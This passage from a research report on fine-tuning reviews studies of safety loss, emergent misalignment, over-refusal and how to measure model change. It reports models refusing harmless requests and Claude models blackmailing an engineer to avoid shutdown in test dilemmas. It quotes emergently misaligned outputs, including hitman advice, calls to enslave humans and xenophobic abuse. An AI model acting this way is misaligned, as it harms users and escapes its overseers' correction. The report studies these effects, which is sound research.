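Even data with no harmful content can weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of 330 harmful requests whose answers received the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. The paper describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and assumes that the original safeguards still work.

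The paper suggests two causes, which could both apply. The model may forget its safety training, or data that always rewards helpfulness may make it less cautious. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a third, that learning a task suppresses attention heads that also support refusal.

Unfamiliar material seems to make the damage worse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained a model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the model's own. This model gave far fewer harmful responses than one trained on the original answers. Training on its own Dolly answers made the model slightly safer at first, but longer training left it slightly less safe than before fine-tuning. Models in the factuality experiments also did better when trained on familiar material.

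The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples with the help of Google's Gemini, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each language version and tested them with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the training language. The table shows the share of these requests that three of the models complied with.

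| Model | Training language | English tests: before | English tests: after | Same-language tests: before | Same-language tests: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | | |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
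| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma complied much more often after every version of the training. Llama trained on Hindi became less safe in English and safer in Hindi. Qwen appears to have become safer everywhere, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general quality declined.

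Training the larger Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally reduced its compliance with harmful requests in English. But the Portuguese-trained version, when tested in Portuguese, complied with four times as many harmful requests as the starting model. A developer who ran only the standard English test could easily have missed this. A general knowledge test would not have helped either, because changes in knowledge scores did not reliably accompany changes in safety across the six models.

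These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and from fairly aggressive training settings. With gentler settings, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English rose to between 37% and 45%, compared with 65% to 77% with the aggressive ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data still clearly reduced safety.

### Losses in publicly shared models

Controlled experiments don't show how much safety and ability models lose in ordinary use. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 public benchmarks to compare Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight relatives that people had fine-tuned and shared on the website Hugging Face. They chose these models partly for their documentation. The table gives the loss in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Negative numbers are improvements, and over-refusal means declining harmless requests.

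| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (base model) | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
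| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all eight | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Mean without the base model | 3.1 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 9.0 |

The published means, including losses of 4.9 points on safety and 9.5 on general ability, count the base model as one of the fine-tuned models. Meta made the Instruct model by giving this base model assistant training, so the base model's low scores reflect the lack of that training. Excluding the base model reduces the mean loss to 3.1 points on safety and almost nothing on cyber misuse.

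Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of the remaining safety loss. The other six models lost an average of only 1.25 points. Aegis's losses on safety, cyber misuse and general ability resemble the base model's, which might mean its makers started from the base model rather than the Instruct version. In that case, the Instruct model would be the wrong baseline for Aegis as well.

General ability fell in all seven fine-tuned models, by more than eight points in five of them. Safety results were more mixed. Vikhr-Instruct improved on both safety measures, while CyberXP_Agent became less likely to help with cyber misuse but did slightly worse on other harmful requests. "Abliterated" usually means that someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals, yet the model with that name lost only 1.9 points on safety. Either the removal had little effect or these benchmarks are poor at detecting it.

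The sample is therefore too small and too varied to estimate the typical safety loss from harmless fine-tuning. It is better evidence that people who download models fine-tuned this way can't assume the original model's test results still apply.

### Refusing too much

Han and Takahashi found a different problem in four models derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. On average, the models scored slightly better than the original on safety but 20 points worse on over-refusal. One model, fine-tuned to call software functions, gained 18 points on safety, but its over-refusal score worsened by 30, which a safety benchmark alone would not have shown.

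Safety training can cause the same problem. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned early open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe replies, most of which declined harmful requests. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer without a noticeable loss of ability. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions worded like dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?"

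Changing the training answers may help more than using fewer of them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical refusal into a statement that the model won't help and a rationale explaining why. It found that the statement was one cause of false refusals, perhaps because a model can easily learn to attach a stock sentence to certain words. Models trained only on the rationales refused fewer harmless requests and only rarely became less safe. Whether the rationale mentioned details of the request also affected how well a model distinguished harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones.

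## When a narrow dataset changes the model's general character

Most of the side effects in the last section involve a single behaviour, such as refusing less often or guessing more. Some narrow datasets change many behaviours at once in a consistent way, as if the model had taken on a different character. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which follows training on harmful examples. Harmless data can cause similar shifts, and Anthropic has used narrow data to improve a model's conduct.

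### Insecure code and eight questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In each task, a user asks for ordinary code and receives code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. One answer copies a file as requested but also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as the researchers expected.

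The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. A GPT-4o judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It also did worse on TruthfulQA than the control models, so training on code had made it less truthful.

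Two of the controls suggest which part of the data mattered. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming tasks was not enough. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in response to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent behind the answers matters, because the same code can help a teacher who requests it or sabotage a user who doesn't know it is insecure. The controls also fit a simpler reading, suggested by a referee for *Nature*, which published the paper. On this reading, the teaching requests are strong harmless cues that keep the effects of training from spreading.

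The rate varied widely between models. It was close to zero in weaker ones and about 50% in GPT-4.1. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues also list results that Chua and colleagues (2025) obtained with other harmful datasets:

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 48% | |
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |

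The format of the test also affects how much misalignment appears. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as Python code, and some that had seemed unaffected in ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers in this format. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil while it continued lists of numbers, then trained a fresh copy on the lists without that instruction. The lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The new copy misbehaved most when the layout of a question resembled the training data. A developer who tests only in a chat format could therefore miss the problem.

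### How it differs from losing refusals

Betley and colleagues also compared these models with "jailbroken" ones, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave harmful advice to people who had not asked for it. An emergently misaligned model could therefore score well on a benchmark of harmful requests, such as AdvBench.

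The referee was not persuaded that the finding was new. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so it would be unsurprising if narrow training weakened refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals protect against users with bad intentions, whereas their model misbehaves with harmless users. The comparison with jailbroken models supports their reply.

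In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained small Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal questions. Refusals also fell in areas they had not targeted, and removing safety refusals did more damage elsewhere than removing cybersecurity refusals. These results are evidence that a developer can't easily switch off refusals for one subject, such as security testing, without affecting others. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, but a fall in refusals doesn't show that a model has begun to volunteer harmful advice.

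### Disputes over rates, judges and data

The referee pointed out that on 48 further questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o was misaligned about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues answered that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions, and that encouraging users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it happens only a few per cent of the time. Their reply is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, which they describe as their main contribution. It gives less support to comparisons between models, since they accept that the exact rate depends on the model and the question.

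The referee also wanted a comparison between the GPT-4o judge and human raters. The researchers had checked that the judge could distinguish a model told to be evil from the same model told to be helpful. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge's ratings, apart from some failures. These checks are probably enough for clear-cut answers, such as those about hitmen, but not for borderline ones.

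Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a better idea of how general the effect is. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause it and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Two judge models from different companies scored the answers. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated:

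shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of tests before training and 70% after, the shift would be 0.4, because the rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 50. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.64 | −6.7 |
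| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.45 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.59 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.43 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.2 |

Six of the eight models hallucinated substantially more, even though the averages leave out any dataset that directly targets hallucination. Part of Ministral's increase may come from its loss of ability, but that can't explain the results for the Qwen3 models. Where a dataset had a harmless version with the same prompts, training on that version caused almost no shift.

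Averaged over the eight models, training on the original insecure-code dataset produced essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. The questions missed this change. The result also suggests that GPT-4o's 20% is a poor predictor of the rate in other models.

Model size also doesn't reliably predict misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment in more capable models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models they tested changed least. The result for Qwen3.8 may come from its unusual design, since most of its layers mix information between words without ordinary attention, and the LoRA training didn't change those parts. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between models could be due to chance.

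The referee's complaint about artificial data is harder to dismiss. Few companies would knowingly train a product on insecure code, and an ordinary dataset would contain only a small share of bad examples by accident. Betley and colleagues agree that the risk is low when a developer checks the data carefully. They worry more about attackers who plant bad examples and developers who train on text from another, flawed model. They also cite 2025 OpenAI research in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, though 25% was enough with bad medical advice. The same research found broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers written by people, but those models also became much less coherent.

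*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how small details of the data can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Shifts from harmless data

Harmless training data can change a model's general character, so developers working on factuality can't ignore the problem even if none of their data is malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird and gets one that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use. The model then gave wrong answers about history and technology, saying that the United States has 38 states and describing the electrical telegraph as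 a major recent invention.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behavior well outside the dataset's subject, an effect called "weird generalization". In one experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. Another dataset contained 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model trained on it took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. No single detail identified him, so checking the training examples one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

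Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data closer to what a company might choose than obsolete names are. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. The data passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the resulting models about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and culture. A judge model rated each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1.

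| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace advice stressing diversity and systemic causes | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

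The models also gave some extreme answers. After training on right-leaning economics in a conversational style, one model produced the claim that genetic differences explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. Such answers mostly came from leading questions, so they are better evidence of what the model can now produce than of what an ordinary user would see. Even training on balanced economics answers moved the model to the right, which suggests that a neutral dataset may not be neutral relative to the starting model.

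Judges from three other providers reproduced the shifts almost exactly, and so did a multiple-choice test without a judge. The effect was smaller on other questions and in another model. On an external set of opinion questions, the model's score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Google's Gemma-3 12B shifted by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the sizes in the table may be specific to GPT-4.1 and the chosen questions.

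The result most relevant to factuality comes from Graham and colleagues, who rewrote 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of pure and contaminated food, while keeping the content accurate. After the model was trained on these answers, its score for firmly challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the fine-tuned one mainly offered sympathy.

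The judge also rated this model as more credulous on health questions, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. That increase deserves less weight because the rating also rose by 0.27 on control questions unrelated to science, so the model's tone probably accounted for part of it. But the model did get worse at correcting false statements after training on accurate ones in a particular voice, as with the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues.

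### Competing explanations

One possible explanation, mentioned earlier, is catastrophic forgetting of the model's safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this with a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no assistant training to forget. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. The test is imperfect. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put each question inside a web program, and a pop-up saying "join my cult" counts as both insecure code and misalignment. Even so, forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

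Another theory is that the model contains something like a set of characters and that training strengthens one of them. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and several others concerned sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Turning the features up or down made misalignment stronger or weaker. This is good evidence that they help cause the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training on code would strengthen them.

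Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the persona theory in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained some copies of Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil character, and trained others on answers that were merely incorrect. The evil-character answers produced much more misalignment on other questions and left general knowledge intact, while the incorrect answers lowered knowledge scores and produced almost no misalignment.

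This shows that character can spread from one subject to another, but the comparison is a little unfair because the evil answers openly display the trait the researchers measured. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Another character they tested is more worrying for factuality. Models trained to make things up confidently on one subject also did so on others, and this trait spread more strongly than the evil one.

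The persona theory still has to explain why a model doesn't simply learn to be evil about cars, or Victorian about birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest thinking of training as a rough form of Bayesian inference, which weighs how well each persona predicts the data against how plausible it was beforehand:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose three personas could explain the fine-tuning data: a modern assistant, a nineteenth-century speaker, and a modern assistant who turns Victorian only when someone mentions birds. If the modern assistant used an archaic name one time in ten, it would do so 208 times in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰⁸, which rules it out. The other two predict the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on their prior probability, P(persona). GPT-4.1's training data includes a great deal by nineteenth-century writers and presumably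 nothing by someone who is Victorian only about birds, so the broader persona is more probable.

Turner and colleagues (2025), whom Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite, tested this idea in research on bad medical advice. At the same level of training performance, models that gave harmful advice only about medicine had larger weight changes than models that became harmful in general. This result agrees with *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and with the two-weight example described earlier.

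*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether different learning schedules could fit the narrow data equally well with less general harm, and found no strong examples. It also found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The starting model therefore seems to determine much of where misalignment will spread.

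Ease of learning and the persona theory are compatible explanations. Training may favour the broad solution because a suitable persona already exists. However, Betley, Cocola and colleagues say their account explains results after the fact and can't yet predict them.

A less psychological explanation is that features overlap inside the network. Models represent more features than they have separate directions for, so strengthening one feature may also strengthen others with similar directions. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Graham and colleagues, propose this as the cause of emergent misalignment. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern with refusals, which weakened most in areas that the early layers represented much like the targeted area.

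Graham and colleagues' results hint that not every shift comes from a persona. In questions about physical directions, their right-leaning models chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than the original model did, and their left-leaning models chose them less often. Neither group changed its preference between east and west. A link between words explains this pattern better than a coherent conservative character would.

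Domingues and colleagues point out that each theory rests on different data, models and training methods, which is partly why researchers have not settled the dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, which casts some doubt on any account that depends on a fixed persona feature.

### Improving character with narrow data

Training on good examples might change a model's behavior beyond the training data, as training on bad ones can. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report some success with this at Anthropic. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model acts on its own and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three such tests.

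| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the tests. This dataset worked as well as one 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour, which training on the test-like data had not improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5,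 whose training used the newer methods.

In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than no training, so distance from the test was not what made the advice effective. Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps it spread to other situations. The results fit this view, although the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

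Training on documents about good behaviour can also help. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that earlier documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first. Hahm and colleagues found the same mechanism with unwanted traits in their experiments with Ducky.

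These results are encouraging, but they come from older Claude models and one company's tests. Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is less hopeful. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of what Kutasov and colleagues tried first also changed behaviour only in narrow contexts. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped how the model played the character named Claude, but it could still play others.

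## How to measure change outside the target

A developer who tested only the trained behaviour would miss most of the side effects described so far. Those tests would show that the model trained on insecure code writes insecure code and that the warm models are warmer. The developer has to compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model on a much wider set of prompts to find the other changes, and run enough tests to tell a real change from chance.

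### Four groups of prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts under the same settings, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The table shows invented results for the biography model on four groups of prompts.

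| Group | Prompts | Starting model succeeds | Fine-tuned model succeeds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain: biographies of new people | 400 | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| New topics: medical questions | 200 | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| New task types: false premises | 200 | 70% | 52% | −18 |
| Behaviours that should not change: refusing harmful requests | 200 | 95% | 88% | −7 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 69.0% | 73.2% | +4.2 |

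The overall success rate rises by 4.2 points, although the model now accepts many more false premises and refuses fewer harmful requests. The gain also depends on the mix of prompts. If the four groups counted equally, the average would rise only from 71.25% to 71.5%. The developer should therefore report each group separately.

The last group would normally test other behavior as well as refusals, such as following instructions, writing code and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. It is easy to neglect because it has no obvious connection with the training. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models trained on 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages about bookings. Their rate of strong refusals on a set of harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. If a product supports several languages, this group needs prompts in each of them, because Hawkins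 and colleagues found that safety could improve in one language and worsen in another.

### What each measure can miss

No single number describes how an answer has changed, so developers usually need several.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | How many more prompts the model gets right or wrong | Changes that don't affect success, such as tone |
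| Precision, correct claims per prompt and abstention rate, together | Whether the claims got better or the model just says less | Whether the claims are relevant or important |
| Win rate against the starting model | Which answer a judge prefers overall | Errors that the judge doesn't notice |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | How much the model knows |
| KL divergence | How far the model's output probabilities have moved | Whether the change is good or bad |

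The second row needs all three figures because precision alone would have hidden the loss of correct information in the biography example. Win rates can also hide lower accuracy, as when the judge preferred the less accurate reasoning models.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is a poor measure of usefulness. If half of a set of statements are true, a model that gives every one a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true statements from the false ones.

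The formula for KL divergence, the measure of change in the forgetting experiments, is:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))

Here p(y) is the fine-tuned model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the starting model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose the starting model answers a yes/no question correctly half the time, and the fine-tuned model 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.19. It would also be 0.19 if the fine-tuned model were right only 20% of the time. Swapping p and q gives 0.22, so a developer who reports KL divergence should say which model comes first.

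There are too many possible longer answers to list, so the developer samples answers from the fine-tuned model and averages ln(p ÷ q) over them. This requires access to both models' probabilities.

A high KL divergence on unrelated prompts is a good reason to read the answers, but a low one doesn't prove the model is safe. If a model goes from giving a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries to once in 100, the divergence is only about 0.04. The largest differences can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) used KL divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and mainly found differences in formatting.

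### Telling a change from chance

Suppose both models answer 1,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model fails on 60 where the starting model succeeded, and succeeds on 35 where it failed. The success rate has therefore fallen by 2.5 points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that figure, is:

√[((60 + 35) ÷ 1,000 − 0.025²) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.0097, or 0.97 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −4.4 to −0.6 points. The loss is probably real, but it could be tiny or fairly serious.

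Pairing the prompts makes the interval much narrower here. Suppose the starting model had succeeded on 800 prompts and the fine-tuned model on 775. If the developer treated these totals as coming from separate sets of prompts, the interval would be about −6.1 to +1.1 percentage points, and the loss could be mistaken for chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting question-by-question differences with paired standard errors whenever two models answer the same test.

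The calculation assumes that the 1,000 prompts are independent. If they are 100 questions, each in ten wordings, and the result never depends on the wording, the developer has only 100 independent results. The standard error is then √10 times larger, or about 3.1 points, and the interval runs from −8.5 to +3.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reports that in practice, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be over three times the usual ones. The usual remedy is to treat each question, with all its wordings and repeats, as one unit.

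A behaviour may have changed even if the confidence interval for the change includes zero. Suppose that, out of 200 harmful requests, a fine-tuned model stops refusing eight and starts refusing four others. The refusal rate changes by −2 percentage points, with an interval from about −5.4 to +1.4, so the developer can't rule out a five-point drop. To support a claim of no important change, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter and check that the whole interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects is a false alarm.

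Detecting rare behaviours takes far more trials than most test sets contain. If a behaviour appears in 0 of 300 trials, its true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no cases. A hundred safe answers about suicide, for example, are weak evidence that a model is safe for a product with a million users.

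Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. A developer who tests 40 behaviours that haven't changed, accepting a 5% risk of error on each, should expect about two. Repeating the test with fresh prompts will remove most of them.

### Random seeds and repeated runs

Those intervals describe one fine-tuned model. Training the same starting model on the same data again can produce a different model, because training depends on a random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which also trained models on their own answers.

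They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized sample of Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs that trained a model on its own answers, this produced 150 versions. Each version answered 440 harmful requests, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied.

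In the most extreme case, Llama complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 requests between models trained on the same data with the same settings. Some of the difference came from randomness in sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7.

Testing the same fine-tuned model five times also gave different scores, which generally varied more than the starting model's. When a user asked for something mean about Asian students, one Llama model criticised the request in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models slightly more harmful on average, but scores overlapped so much across seeds that a researcher who used only one seed might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

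The central finding holds despite this variation, since fine-tuning substantially increased harmful compliance for both models on both datasets. The variation matters more for small differences, such as those between two datasets or two remedies. A nine-point range across five scores suggests a standard deviation of roughly four points. With five seeds for each of two training recipes, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about six points, so a three-point improvement from one seed is very weak evidence of a real difference.

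A developer releasing a single model needs to test it several times, at the temperatures users will have. Anyone claiming that a training method is safe also needs to repeat the training with different seeds. The cost of repeated training can be an obstacle even for researchers. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly cost Fraser and colleagues about $38, so they used several seeds only with the cheaper Alpaca data.

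They also found that counting refusals doesn't show how harmful the other answers are. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy and Mistral with a list of abuse. Both replies counted as compliance, but a toxicity checker scored them 0.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### SafeTune, a shared set of tests

Results from different studies are hard to compare when each uses its own prompts, judges and settings. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that runs the same tests on any fine-tuned model. SafeTune averages refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and reports refusals of harmless requests separately. It also tests general abilities and, in most cases, the skill the training was meant to improve.

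To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the percentage-point change in the average refusal rate.

| Model | Starting rate | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | | |
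| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | | |

Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on code hardly affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals, so a developer can't predict the damage from the subject of the data. Every figure comes from one seed and one run. Given the variation that Fraser and colleagues found, the small changes after maths training could be chance, but the large losses are very unlikely to be.

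Even with shared tests, an average can hide large differences between results. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Its average refusal rate of about 57% is far from both. A high refusal rate can also hide lost ability. One method for restoring refusals reduced a model's score on school maths to zero, which the developer would have missed without the ability tests.

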